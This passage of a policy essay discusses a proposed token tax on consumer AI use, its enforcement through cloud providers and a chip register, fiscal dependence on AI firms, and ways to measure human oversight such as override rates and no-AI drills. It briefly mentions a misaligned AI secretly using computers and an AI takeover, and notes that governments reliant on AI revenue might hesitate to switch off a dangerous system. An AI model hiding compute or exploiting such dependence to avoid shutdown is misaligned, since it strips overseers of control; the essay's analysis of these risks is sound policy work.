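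A token tax would add a percentage to what customers pay for using a model. At a rate of 10 percent, a household that used $20 of AI a month would pay $2. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, even if the computers were abroad, so countries without AI companies would also benefit. Cloud providers would check the number of tokens a developer reported. If they couldn't verify it, officials would charge an amount based on average use, much as Norway does with oil. Officials would demand access to the developer's systems only as a last resort.

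Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. A delivery company that used AI to manage its vans would pay no tax on the tokens it used. The tax would therefore do little to discourage firms from replacing workers, unlike the tax on each automated task that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose. Its revenue could still pay for benefits or retraining.

Companies could also avoid the tax by running open models on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to detect this. Such a register might also help governments find computers that a misaligned AI was using, so it could help with both an economic problem and a takeover. It would also give governments more power to monitor citizens. The United States or China might threaten tariffs against countries that adopted the tax, so Irwin and colleagues suggest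 that groups of countries introduce it together.

Even a successful token tax would leave the government dependent on AI companies for revenue, much as oil states depend on oil. The government might then hesitate to switch off a dangerous system if taxes on it funded pensions. Public ownership has a similar weakness. Voters who lived on dividends from a national fund of AI shares might oppose a pause in AI development that would reduce their income. Spreading the fund's money across many industries would reduce this pressure, though in a heavily automated economy most industries might rely on the same AI.

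Governments could measure human influence to learn whether taxes and ownership were protecting people's power or only their incomes. Besides ownership and tax revenue, they could track how often officials overruled an AI. These figures would need careful interpretation, because a person who approves every decision may have no real control. In one study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, doctors who had used AI for several months became about 6 percent worse at finding tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

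Organisations could instead run drills in which staff try to catch a planted error or do the work without AI. A hospital might switch off its diagnostic software for a day each month and measure how well its doctors diagnose patients without it. These drills would help with several channels, since people who can still do the work are better able to correct a bad target, recover from a shock or replace a misaligned system. They would also cost money, so a hospital that skipped them would look more efficient as long as its software worked.
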